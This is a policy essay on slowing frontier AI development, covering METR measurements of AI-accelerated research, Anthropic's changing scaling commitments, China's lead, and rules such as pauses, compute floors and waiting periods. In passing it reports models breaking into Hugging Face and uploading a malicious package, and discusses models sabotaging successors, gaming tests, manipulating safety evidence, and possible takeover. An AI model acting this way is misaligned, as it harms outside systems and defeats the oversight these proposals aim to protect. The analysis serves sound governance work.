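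METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding may hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

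The shape of the curve matters as much as the average rate of progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the points quite well. A one-off jump is less worrying than a steady doubling because it may not happen again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that unreleased models rule out a jump with no change of pace, though someone who looks only at released models can still argue for one. A trigger for slowing down that relies on public models would therefore go off late.

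After eleven weeks of work with internal data, it was still unclear whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. The best estimate was just under 2, and the uncertainty interval extended well above and below that. Anyone writing such a trigger has to decide beforehand how to handle uncertainty. Requiring a slowdown once the upper end of the interval passed 2 would have made Anthropic slow down in November, while requiring one only once the lower end passed 2 would have let it continue at full speed.

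### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic's view of its threshold changed several times in 2026. After the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging such things. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

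METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

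On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports another change, between successive versions of the company's share prospectus. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

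Benchmarks lag behind research, and by the time they show a faster trend, the work that caused it is over. Acting on a forecast therefore makes sense, but a forecast is harder to check than a benchmark result. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The threshold also requires only a weak response. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, full records of its critical AI development, more systematic alignment tests and public reports with outside review. These measures are useful, but they don't oblige the company to slow down. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company did postpone training its next model that month, though Amodei said the aim was a "higher standard of safety" and not a response to any particular incident.

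### Incidents

An incident can prompt a developer to slow down without any index or forecast. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the more capable one and paused parts of its development. A benchmark score seems very unlikely to have the same effect.

Still, OpenAI worked out its response after the break-in, and by late July it had not confirmed whether its pledge to pause at the "critical" level applied. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. A rule written beforehand could have required that if a model gains unauthorised access to outside systems, work on that line of models stops until independent investigators have found the cause and tested a remedy. METR, which has since published a brief investigation of how the agents behaved and reasoned, could do such work.

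The rule would also need a scale of severity. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library for Python. It is much easier to decide before an incident like this than in the week afterwards whether it calls for the same response as a break-in at another company.

Incidents alone are a poor trigger for a slowdown because, as the AI Futures Project points out, the first serious one may be irreversible. The number reported also depends on luck and on how honest companies are. A company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes what goes wrong will report more incidents than a careless one, and a rule that punishes every report gives companies a reason to look less closely for problems.

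### Overall risk

Assessors could instead estimate the danger directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that several outside groups, each with the same access as an employee, forecast the chance of catastrophe from a company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay under a risk ceiling, the maximum permitted probability of catastrophe per month. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A ceiling of about 1% a month for each of three companies would reduce this to around 40% over roughly a year and a half. That is still an enormous risk compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

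A ceiling has the advantage of counting safeguards as well as capabilities. A developer with a strong safety case could move faster, and one that caught its model sabotaging its successor would have to withdraw the model. A limit on computing power would not achieve this. The drawback is that the estimates depend on people's judgement. The project expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe, and says it is hard to build an institution that resists this pressure. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The event is also hard to define, because people could dispute an early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, while a late one would leave no time to act.

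Anthropic publishes broader risk assessments every three to six months, and here it does name its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, as the decision-makers. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the assessment if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would pose the danger anyway. Stelling and colleagues had warned about such reasoning. If every company measures its risk against its competitors' risk, standards can fall everywhere without anyone exceeding a limit.

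### How Anthropic's promise to halt became conditional

Anthropic's first scaling policy dates from September 2023. According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed the company to halting training or deployment if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a finished model that had passed a capability threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

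A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations were more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because the total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

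*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, predicted that people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It argued that the old promise to stop had never been as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true but not very comforting. A promise to stop matters most when stopping requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had come about.

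Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a long pause but weaker for a short one, since a developer several months ahead can stop for some of that time without losing first place. Anthropic seems to partly accept this, because it still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. That evidence will be hard to get while several companies are close to each other at the frontier. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

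In June the company said it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware's comment that this was "obviously not going to happen" now looks too confident, because by September the heads of the rival companies had endorsed slowing down in principle, although there is still no verification.

### Starting now or waiting for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time the Automated Coder arrives, its milestone for AI that fully automates software engineering. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In August, the team's median forecasts for the milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting aggressive pacing immediately would be clearly good, while others expected it to be neutral or only slightly good.

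The case for waiting is that a slowdown today adds more time to the period before the milestone than to the more dangerous period after it. An early slowdown may also use up part of the lead over China, although the project is unsure about this. If security at American companies is poor but improving, racing ahead could give Chinese developers better models to steal.

One argument against waiting for the milestone is that a government that plans to act then may change its mind. Another is that experts may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it reaches a more dangerous one. This second risk is serious because the milestone is defined by what a company would do in a choice it never has to make.

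Forecasts are not much of a safeguard either. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra thinks METR's results, taken at face value, imply much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. If that is right, the Automated Coder may be so close that it hardly matters whether the slowdown starts now or later.

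The whole AI Futures team agreed that moderate pacing should start immediately, so that companies and officials learn how to do it before stricter pacing is needed. This is the most convincing position, because the practice will be useful whenever the Automated Coder milestone arrives. The stricter measures could then depend on a measurable threshold, such as a research speedup of 1.5 times, without waiting for agreement that the milestone has been reached.

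### Speeding up again

The measure used to trigger a slowdown often cannot be used to decide when to end it. If a company slows down because AI has doubled its research speed, the slowdown itself will bring the speed back under the threshold without making anyone safer. A fixed end date, like the six months in the 2023 open letter, has a similar fault, since it arrives whether or not the safety work is finished.

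Better evidence would show that the safeguards work. If a model has broken into a computer system, investigators should be able to explain why, reproduce the behaviour in a sealed environment and show that the remedy works in situations that were not in the model's training. If a test has found weapons-related abilities, skilled attackers should have tested the new protections and been unable to get past them.

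Anthropic has shown that a developer can set goals of this kind. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways round a model's protections) that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company compared its automated system with bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal had a measure, a comparison and a deadline, but it covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success.

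Evidence of safety also becomes less trustworthy as models improve, because AI systems may do much of the research behind it. Anthropic recommends that developers who pass its automated-research threshold consider whether their models have manipulated key evidence. A model that behaves well in tests during a pause may just have learned to recognise the tests.

Competition is another reason to speed up, and it has nothing to do with safeguards. The AI Futures Project would let American companies accelerate again if China were about to dominate AI, and would relax the risk ceiling if Chinese developers sped up. That may be the right choice, but a rival being close gives a company no new evidence about whether its own models are safe. A company that resumes for this reason should have to say so.

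Commercial pressure makes these judgements harder. A pause costs revenue every week, and Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history when METR's findings came out. The August risk report shows how this pressure can affect what a company reports without any dishonesty. Anthropic had some grounds for writing "not yet by a factor of 2", because it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and the published wording was more convenient for a company that wanted to avoid a pause.

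The November announcement is limited evidence of candour, because investors may well regard research at double speed as good news and passing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Nobody knows whether Anthropic or any other company would as readily announce passing a threshold that required it to stop training.

Outside reviewers could help. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but the reviewers only comment on its assessments, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer still decide. A stronger arrangement would let a company stop whenever it liked but require independent assessors to agree before it resumed.

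## How long a delay can last before rivals catch up

A developer that slows down uses up part of its lead, and Amodei has long treated a lead as time to spend on safety. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he imagined that the United States was two years ahead and spent six months of that making its own systems safe, which would leave it eighteen months ahead. That is correct only if China keeps moving at the same speed while the United States slows down. China would probably slow down too, because its developers learn a lot from American models.

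### Company leads and the national lead

A single company that paused would have far less than two years before rivals caught up. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Rankings also change quickly. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. If the leading US company paused alone, other US companies would probably pass it before any Chinese developer did.

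If one US company slowed down alone, the country's lead over China would hardly change. If all the US companies slow down together, none of them has to fall behind the others, but they reduce that national lead.

### How far behind China is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

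Other estimates compare test scores and make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that it was around 3% by October, the lowest on record.

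A percentage gap in scores is hard to convert into time without a rate of progress. If the best American scores rise by 1% a month, a 3% gap is three months of progress, but if they rise by 3% a month, it is only one. Scores also bunch together when the best models approach full marks. The date of the comparison matters too, since Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier in July than it did two months later. Rankings of public models also leave out unreleased models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The estimates in months fit that description reasonably well, and none comes near two years.

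### How capability spreads to followers

China could need a year to make up a six-month lead because its developers rely on American ones for part of their progress. One way they do this is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

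Followers can also copy methods from published papers or steal them. A developer that knows which training method worked can skip the experiments that failed. The most direct way to copy a rival is to steal its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because whoever has the weights can run the model without having trained it.

Distillation and copying can only pass on what the leader already has. When the leader halts, the follower at first keeps learning quickly from a much better model, but there is less to learn as it gets closer, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into an equation. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount *a* from its own research, plus a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

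(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Gan then works backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates. If a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has halted, about 80% of the follower's progress before the halt must have come from the leader. With a four-month lead the share is 94%, and with an eight-month lead it is 58%. Nobody has measured these shares directly. Gan derives them from the project's judgement that China would need about a year to catch up, so they cannot support that judgement.

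The commentary *America First* offers some independent support for the general idea. It discusses a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what explains the success of Chinese models, and concludes that pacing American development would plausibly also slow open models (those whose weights anyone can download) elsewhere. It says it is unclear how confident Leech is in the numbers.

### A full halt and half speed

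Suppose the United States is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at its full speed, and China is keeping pace. In the simplest case, China continues at that speed whatever the United States does. The other case below follows Gan's equation. China gets 20% of its progress from its own research and 80% from the United States, so the progress it gets from the United States each month equals about 13% of the gap. Both cases assume that China's own research runs at a steady speed and that nobody steals a finished model.

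| US policy | Gap if China's speed never changes | Gap if 80% of China's progress comes from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt, after 6 months | 0 | 1.9 months |
| Full halt, after 12 months | China 6 months ahead | 0 |
| Half speed, after 6 months | 3 months | 3.9 months |
| Half speed, after 12 months | 0 | 3.0 months |
| Half speed, indefinitely | China pulls further ahead | Settles at about 2.3 months |

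If China's speed never changes, the lead is a fixed amount of time. Halting for six months and running at half speed for twelve both delay American development by six months and use up the whole lead. If China depends on American progress, the United States can run at half speed indefinitely, because Chinese research alone would move at only a fifth of full American speed. But the United States has to stay above that fifth. If it slowed to a tenth of full speed, China would overtake it after about sixteen months.

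A year at half speed would still leave the United States less time to pause in a later emergency, because China would then need only about eight months to catch a halted leader, down from twelve. The United States could regain part of a lost lead, though. If it halted for a year, let China draw level and then returned to full speed, it would be almost five months ahead again a year later, assuming that China's own research stays slow and that nothing irreversible happens while the two are level.

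These calculations overstate how long the leader can delay because they assume steady speeds. China's computing power would keep growing during an American halt, and better models would speed up Chinese research too. Gan's full model includes both effects and still gives twelve months, but only because Gan chose its other numbers to match that estimate. In his simulations, a US-only pause can therefore last at most twelve months. Growth in computing power also shortens the time a follower needs to catch up, even when both countries pause under an agreement.

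### How slowing down could enlarge the lead

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a powerful state's intelligence service. If they race to build superhuman AI, China might therefore have it almost immediately after they do. The project suggests that slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States further ahead at the level of capability where a lead matters most.

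Suppose American companies could build a given model in twelve months with weak security, or in eighteen months with strong security. If security is weak and spies copy the weights, the lead is gone within days. Strong security would force China to build its own model, and even a three-month lead is better than none. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) likewise calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take most of it overnight.

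Better security also helps against slower leaks. If it halved the share of the gap that China closes each month in the example above, the United States could run at 60% of full speed and still keep its six-month gap. The gap would grow at any higher speed, and would grow most at full speed, eventually reaching twelve months. Better security therefore gives the United States room to slow down without losing its current lead, but slowing down would still leave it with a smaller lead than full speed would. A slowdown would enlarge the lead only if it brought about security improvements that would not have happened otherwise.

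Strict security slows research, since fewer people can use the best models and engineers have to spend time on defences, so a company in a close race has little reason to adopt it. Parrack expects that companies would also need outside help, probably from the government, to defend against a foreign state. Security has to improve before companies build the models most worth stealing, and the improvements cannot recover methods that a rival already has.

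Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers, which ordinary customers can get. To prevent it, a company would have to detect and block the accounts responsible or keep its best models off the market. Ahmed's report suggests that a crackdown of this kind has begun to have an effect, but export controls came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

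In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which capability spreads lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. The simulations therefore do not show that security, which slows the spread, works better than restricting chips, which slows the follower's research, and they leave out the cost of both. They do suggest that even a large improvement in security would delay rivals by months rather than years, unless it prevents the theft of a finished model.

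### Chips as a way to buy time

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. His reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if those projects also avoided the risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

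Anyone who accepts this limit but wants more time has to lengthen the lead, and Amodei wants to do that with export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In November he again called for both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Amodei's company, Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

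Chinese executives have said that the restrictions hurt. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the developer DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

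Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and thinks it matters more than a few months' lead in research. A leading US company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is much smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. The US company could match its counterpart with less than a third of its chips. If it used 57% of its chips, twice as many as its counterpart has, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and could put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* translated a tenfold compute advantage into a lead of one or two years.

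This is hard to reconcile with a gap of a few months between the actual models. Leaks could explain much of the difference, in which case security is the best way to turn the estimated lead into an actual one. Or computing power may matter less than Parrack thinks, in which case chip controls would delay rivals less than Amodei hopes. The advantage would also shrink if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

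A slowdown may shorten a developer's lead by less time than the slowdown lasts. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If going more slowly prevents some accidents like these, the time saved would offset part of the delay.

### Whether China would slow down too

All the calculations so far assume that China develops AI as fast as it can. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow an American slowdown because its government also wants AI to be safe. There is some evidence of concern. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples. But ABC News also reports that top Chinese leaders want to accelerate AI development and become self-reliant in technology. Chen also worried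 that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political security. His concerns are a reason to expect tighter control of AI in China, but only a weak reason to expect slower research.

Amodei's plan may also make a voluntary Chinese slowdown less likely. China's commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. This commercial interest gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss Anthropic's argument, even if the argument is sound.

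Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a single "lead" decides much. One country can have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or energy, and an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American development before the advantage became permanent. By that reasoning, a longer American lead allows more time for safety work but also increases China's incentive to act before that time is up.

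## Choosing what to slow: release, training, computing power or AI-run research

A developer with a few months to spare still has to decide what to slow down. Developers use chips and researchers to run experiments and train a new model. They use that model in-house, often for research on its successor, and give customers access at some point along the way. Rules can apply at any of these stages. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four rules: a pause, compute floors, a waiting period and a risk ceiling. Companies and officials already slow public release, but this does the least to slow the frontier.

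### Slower public release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model first to a small group, such as security firms, then to more customers, and finally to everyone. It waits between stages to see what goes wrong. Outsiders can check most of this for themselves because they know whether they can use the model.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, makes a good case for such gaps. When humans did nearly all AI research, their slowness created "automatic buffers" between models. Researchers used the time to find out what a model could do and design better tests, while everyone else adapted and repaired their own systems. Hammond thinks the buffers are already too short. METR could not measure how long the latest models can work alone beyond about 13 hours, and defenders had little time to prepare for freely downloadable models that can hack as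 well as Claude Mythos. Staged release restores some of that time and also delays distillation by foreign rivals.

While a release is delayed, the developer's internal models keep improving, so a fixed delay leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. A six-month delay puts customers three models behind a company that finishes a new model every two months, and thirteen behind one that finishes a new model every two weeks. Hammond extended the recent trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense, and suspected that companies would by then keep new models private by default.

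IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, considers this gap a danger in itself, because a company with much better models than everyone else could gain great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. Staged release therefore protects reasonably well against misuse by customers but poorly against self-improvement inside a company, and it makes the concentration of power worse. A company could also get around staged release by calling a very large group of customers a "preview".

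### A pause with every chip serving customers

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options is a pause that also covers in-house models. One way to enforce it is to let a company use its computing power only to run existing models for outside customers. Any chips that customers don't need stand idle. The company can't train a model, run experiments or use its own models for research.

Inspectors have to confirm that no chip is training or improving a model. Gan cites research showing that an outsider can tell training from inference, but this is not quite enough, because modern training includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and the developer trains it on the results. During the attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. A company could have a friendly firm buy the attempts as a customer, grade them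 and send them back for use after the pause. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or on records of how customers used the models.

Two weaknesses remain. A company that sees the pause coming can generate training data in advance, and its human engineers can keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Neither lets the company train a frontier model during the pause, but both would help it restart faster.

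This kind of pause also stops safety research that needs chips. The project would like that research to continue, but someone would then have to distinguish it from capability research, which is hard to arrange quickly. The project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready. It might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off.

An early pause may be safer than a late one. In a scenario that Gan built from the project's figures, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from the Automated Coder to beating top experts at virtually everything. Even with no safety progress, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company's chips multiply while it waits and it later spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk,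 because the company waits with a dangerous model in use. The benefit of pausing early assumes that the danger of moving to stronger models rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the benefit could disappear, which is the usual worry about overhang.

Amodei rejects a pause, but Lifland wrote in December that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The next step would be to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Because the pause is meant to start a negotiation, its value depends heavily on whether China responds.

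### Compute floors

A compute floor is a minimum share of a company's computing power reserved for a stated use. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70% serves outside customers and at least 25% goes to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, including training.

A 70% floor on customers' share of compute would be a drastic change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Customers therefore accounted for at most 27%, and the floor would multiply their share by more than two and a half. Anthropic has told investors that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but any company selling that much more would probably have to cut its prices.

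Most of the slowing comes from the customer floor. With only a safety floor, a company could take the 25% from its customers and continue capability research at the same speed. That could still help, because in Gan's model each new capability then arrives on its original date, but the company knows more about safety by then. Taking the chips from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

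Gan finds that when research uses more than about 64% of compute, customers lose less if chips are taken from capability research. The lab that uses 73% of its compute for purposes other than serving customers seems to be past that point, although the 73% includes other uses, such as safety research. In the main example, taking chips from customers early in the 18 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers give up about 11.5% of the service they would have received in that period. These figures come from a model based on the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, so they are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

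#### Why safety research has to be published

A regulator that requires companies to do safety research has to know which research counts. Most research mixes safety and capability work. For instance, a method that makes a model's reasoning easier to check may also improve that reasoning. A company also knows far more about its own work than the regulator does, and has a strong incentive to describe capability research as safety research.

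The AI Futures Project would require the company to publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. If the company used $100 million worth of this compute to discover a better way to train models, its rivals would get the method free, so it would do better to look for such methods with the 5% of its compute that it can keep secret. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, rather than judge its purpose. A company could also meet the safety compute minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

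Very strict publication rules could make the research less useful. Researchers would avoid experimenting on the company's real code and methods, because publication would reveal them, and might end up studying models that differ from the ones that matter. The project would therefore exempt some code from publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture (how its parts fit together). Researchers could ask auditors for more exemptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was published.

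The exemptions weaken the incentive somewhat, because publishing a discovery doesn't help rivals much if it works only with a secret architecture. Publication also gives the results to Chinese developers, which is partly why the project would have American companies publish all their research only if other countries did the same.

The project would start with a safety floor of about 5%, so low that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities. It would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to roughly 25%. The project also seriously considers having auditors judge the research directly and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. The floor would then depend on that gain.

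The idea of reserving compute for safety predates these proposals. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Because that amount is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company buys more chips, whereas a floor set as a percentage of total compute would grow with each purchase.

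#### What the floors do to progress

In Gan's model, research speed varies with the square root of research compute, so cutting that compute by 90% slows research by less than 90%. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research will help capabilities as much as another 5% of a company's compute would, so the floors leave capability research with the equivalent of 10%. If its models and total number of chips stayed the same, a company that used to spend 50% of its compute on capability research would do that research at about 45% of its former speed.

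By Gan's equations, the 18-month advance would take about 28 months, but most of the extra time would come early. The first half of the capability range would take 24.5 months instead of 15.1, and the second half would take 3.7 months instead of 2.9. In the second half, the models would be speeding up research so much that the company would get through the most dangerous part almost as fast as before.

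The AI Futures Project's own projections have the same pattern. They come from a model, described in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and updated since, that predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder and superintelligence. If the floors begin at the Automated Coder, most of the time they add comes at relatively low capability levels. The project considers this the floors' main fault, because it would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

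Percentage floors also become less restrictive as companies grow. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 5% of its compute in 20 months will be about as much as 50% is today. A company held to a fixed share might buy extra chips to regain its speed. The project would therefore have the government measure the capabilities of internal models, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and raise the floors if progress was too fast.

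### A waiting period before a model may do AI research

The AI Futures Project's next option is a waiting period, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it for research on future models. In the project's example, it lasts nine months. A company could still train a new model and sell it immediately, but its own researchers would have to use an older one.

The public would then get each new model before it started work on its successor, the reverse of the order under staged release. The rule would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its goals.

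A waiting period slows progress most when self-improvement is fast. If better models doubled the speed of research every 18 months, researchers using a nine-month-old model would work at about 71% of the speed that the newest model would allow. If research speed doubled every three months, the figure would be 12.5%. Someone who doubts that rapid self-improvement is coming can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research much.

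In the AI Futures Project's projections, a nine-month waiting period leads to faster progress than compute floors at low capability levels, and slower progress at high ones. Shorter waits delay progress much less. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran two shorter waits through the project's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Projected delay to superintelligence |
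|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted | 37 days |
| 60 days, the shortest period Amodei proposes for the industry | 126 days |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The resulting delays are short because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Scaling their figures up to nine months isn't safe because the delay doesn't grow in proportion to the wait. Going from 14 to 60 days makes the wait 4.3 times as long but the delay only 3.4 times as long.

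#### When the clock starts

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposals objected that it would be hard to say when a model's training has ended. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may keep training it for months. If the waiting period began with the first checkpoint, a company could start it with an early, weak version and keep improving the model during the wait.

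annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives each version its own clock. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. For a set number of days afterwards, it may use that version internally only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a model works for a long time.

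The company may keep training the model during the wait, but the improved version needs a hash and a wait of its own. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and ideas would pile up unused until training resumed. The rule covers a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version early to deal with a particular incident, such as a model already doing damage.

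The same reader worried that under a nine-month wait, capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. This is partly right. Customers using the new models would find many of their faults, but would learn little about how the models behave when doing AI research, where sabotage would matter most. A company could study that behavior in controlled tests during the wait, if the rule allowed it.

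Enforcing the rule means looking at what a model is doing and deciding whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is manageable with some practice. Ordinary software engineering is a hard case, because the same code might serve customers or a training run. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Another option is to let the newest models do safety research only within a published safety allocation.

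A company might also have a new model write training data for an older one that is already allowed to do AI research. This would make the older model more capable, even though the new one had officially done no AI research. A good rule would treat the retrained model as new and restart its waiting period.

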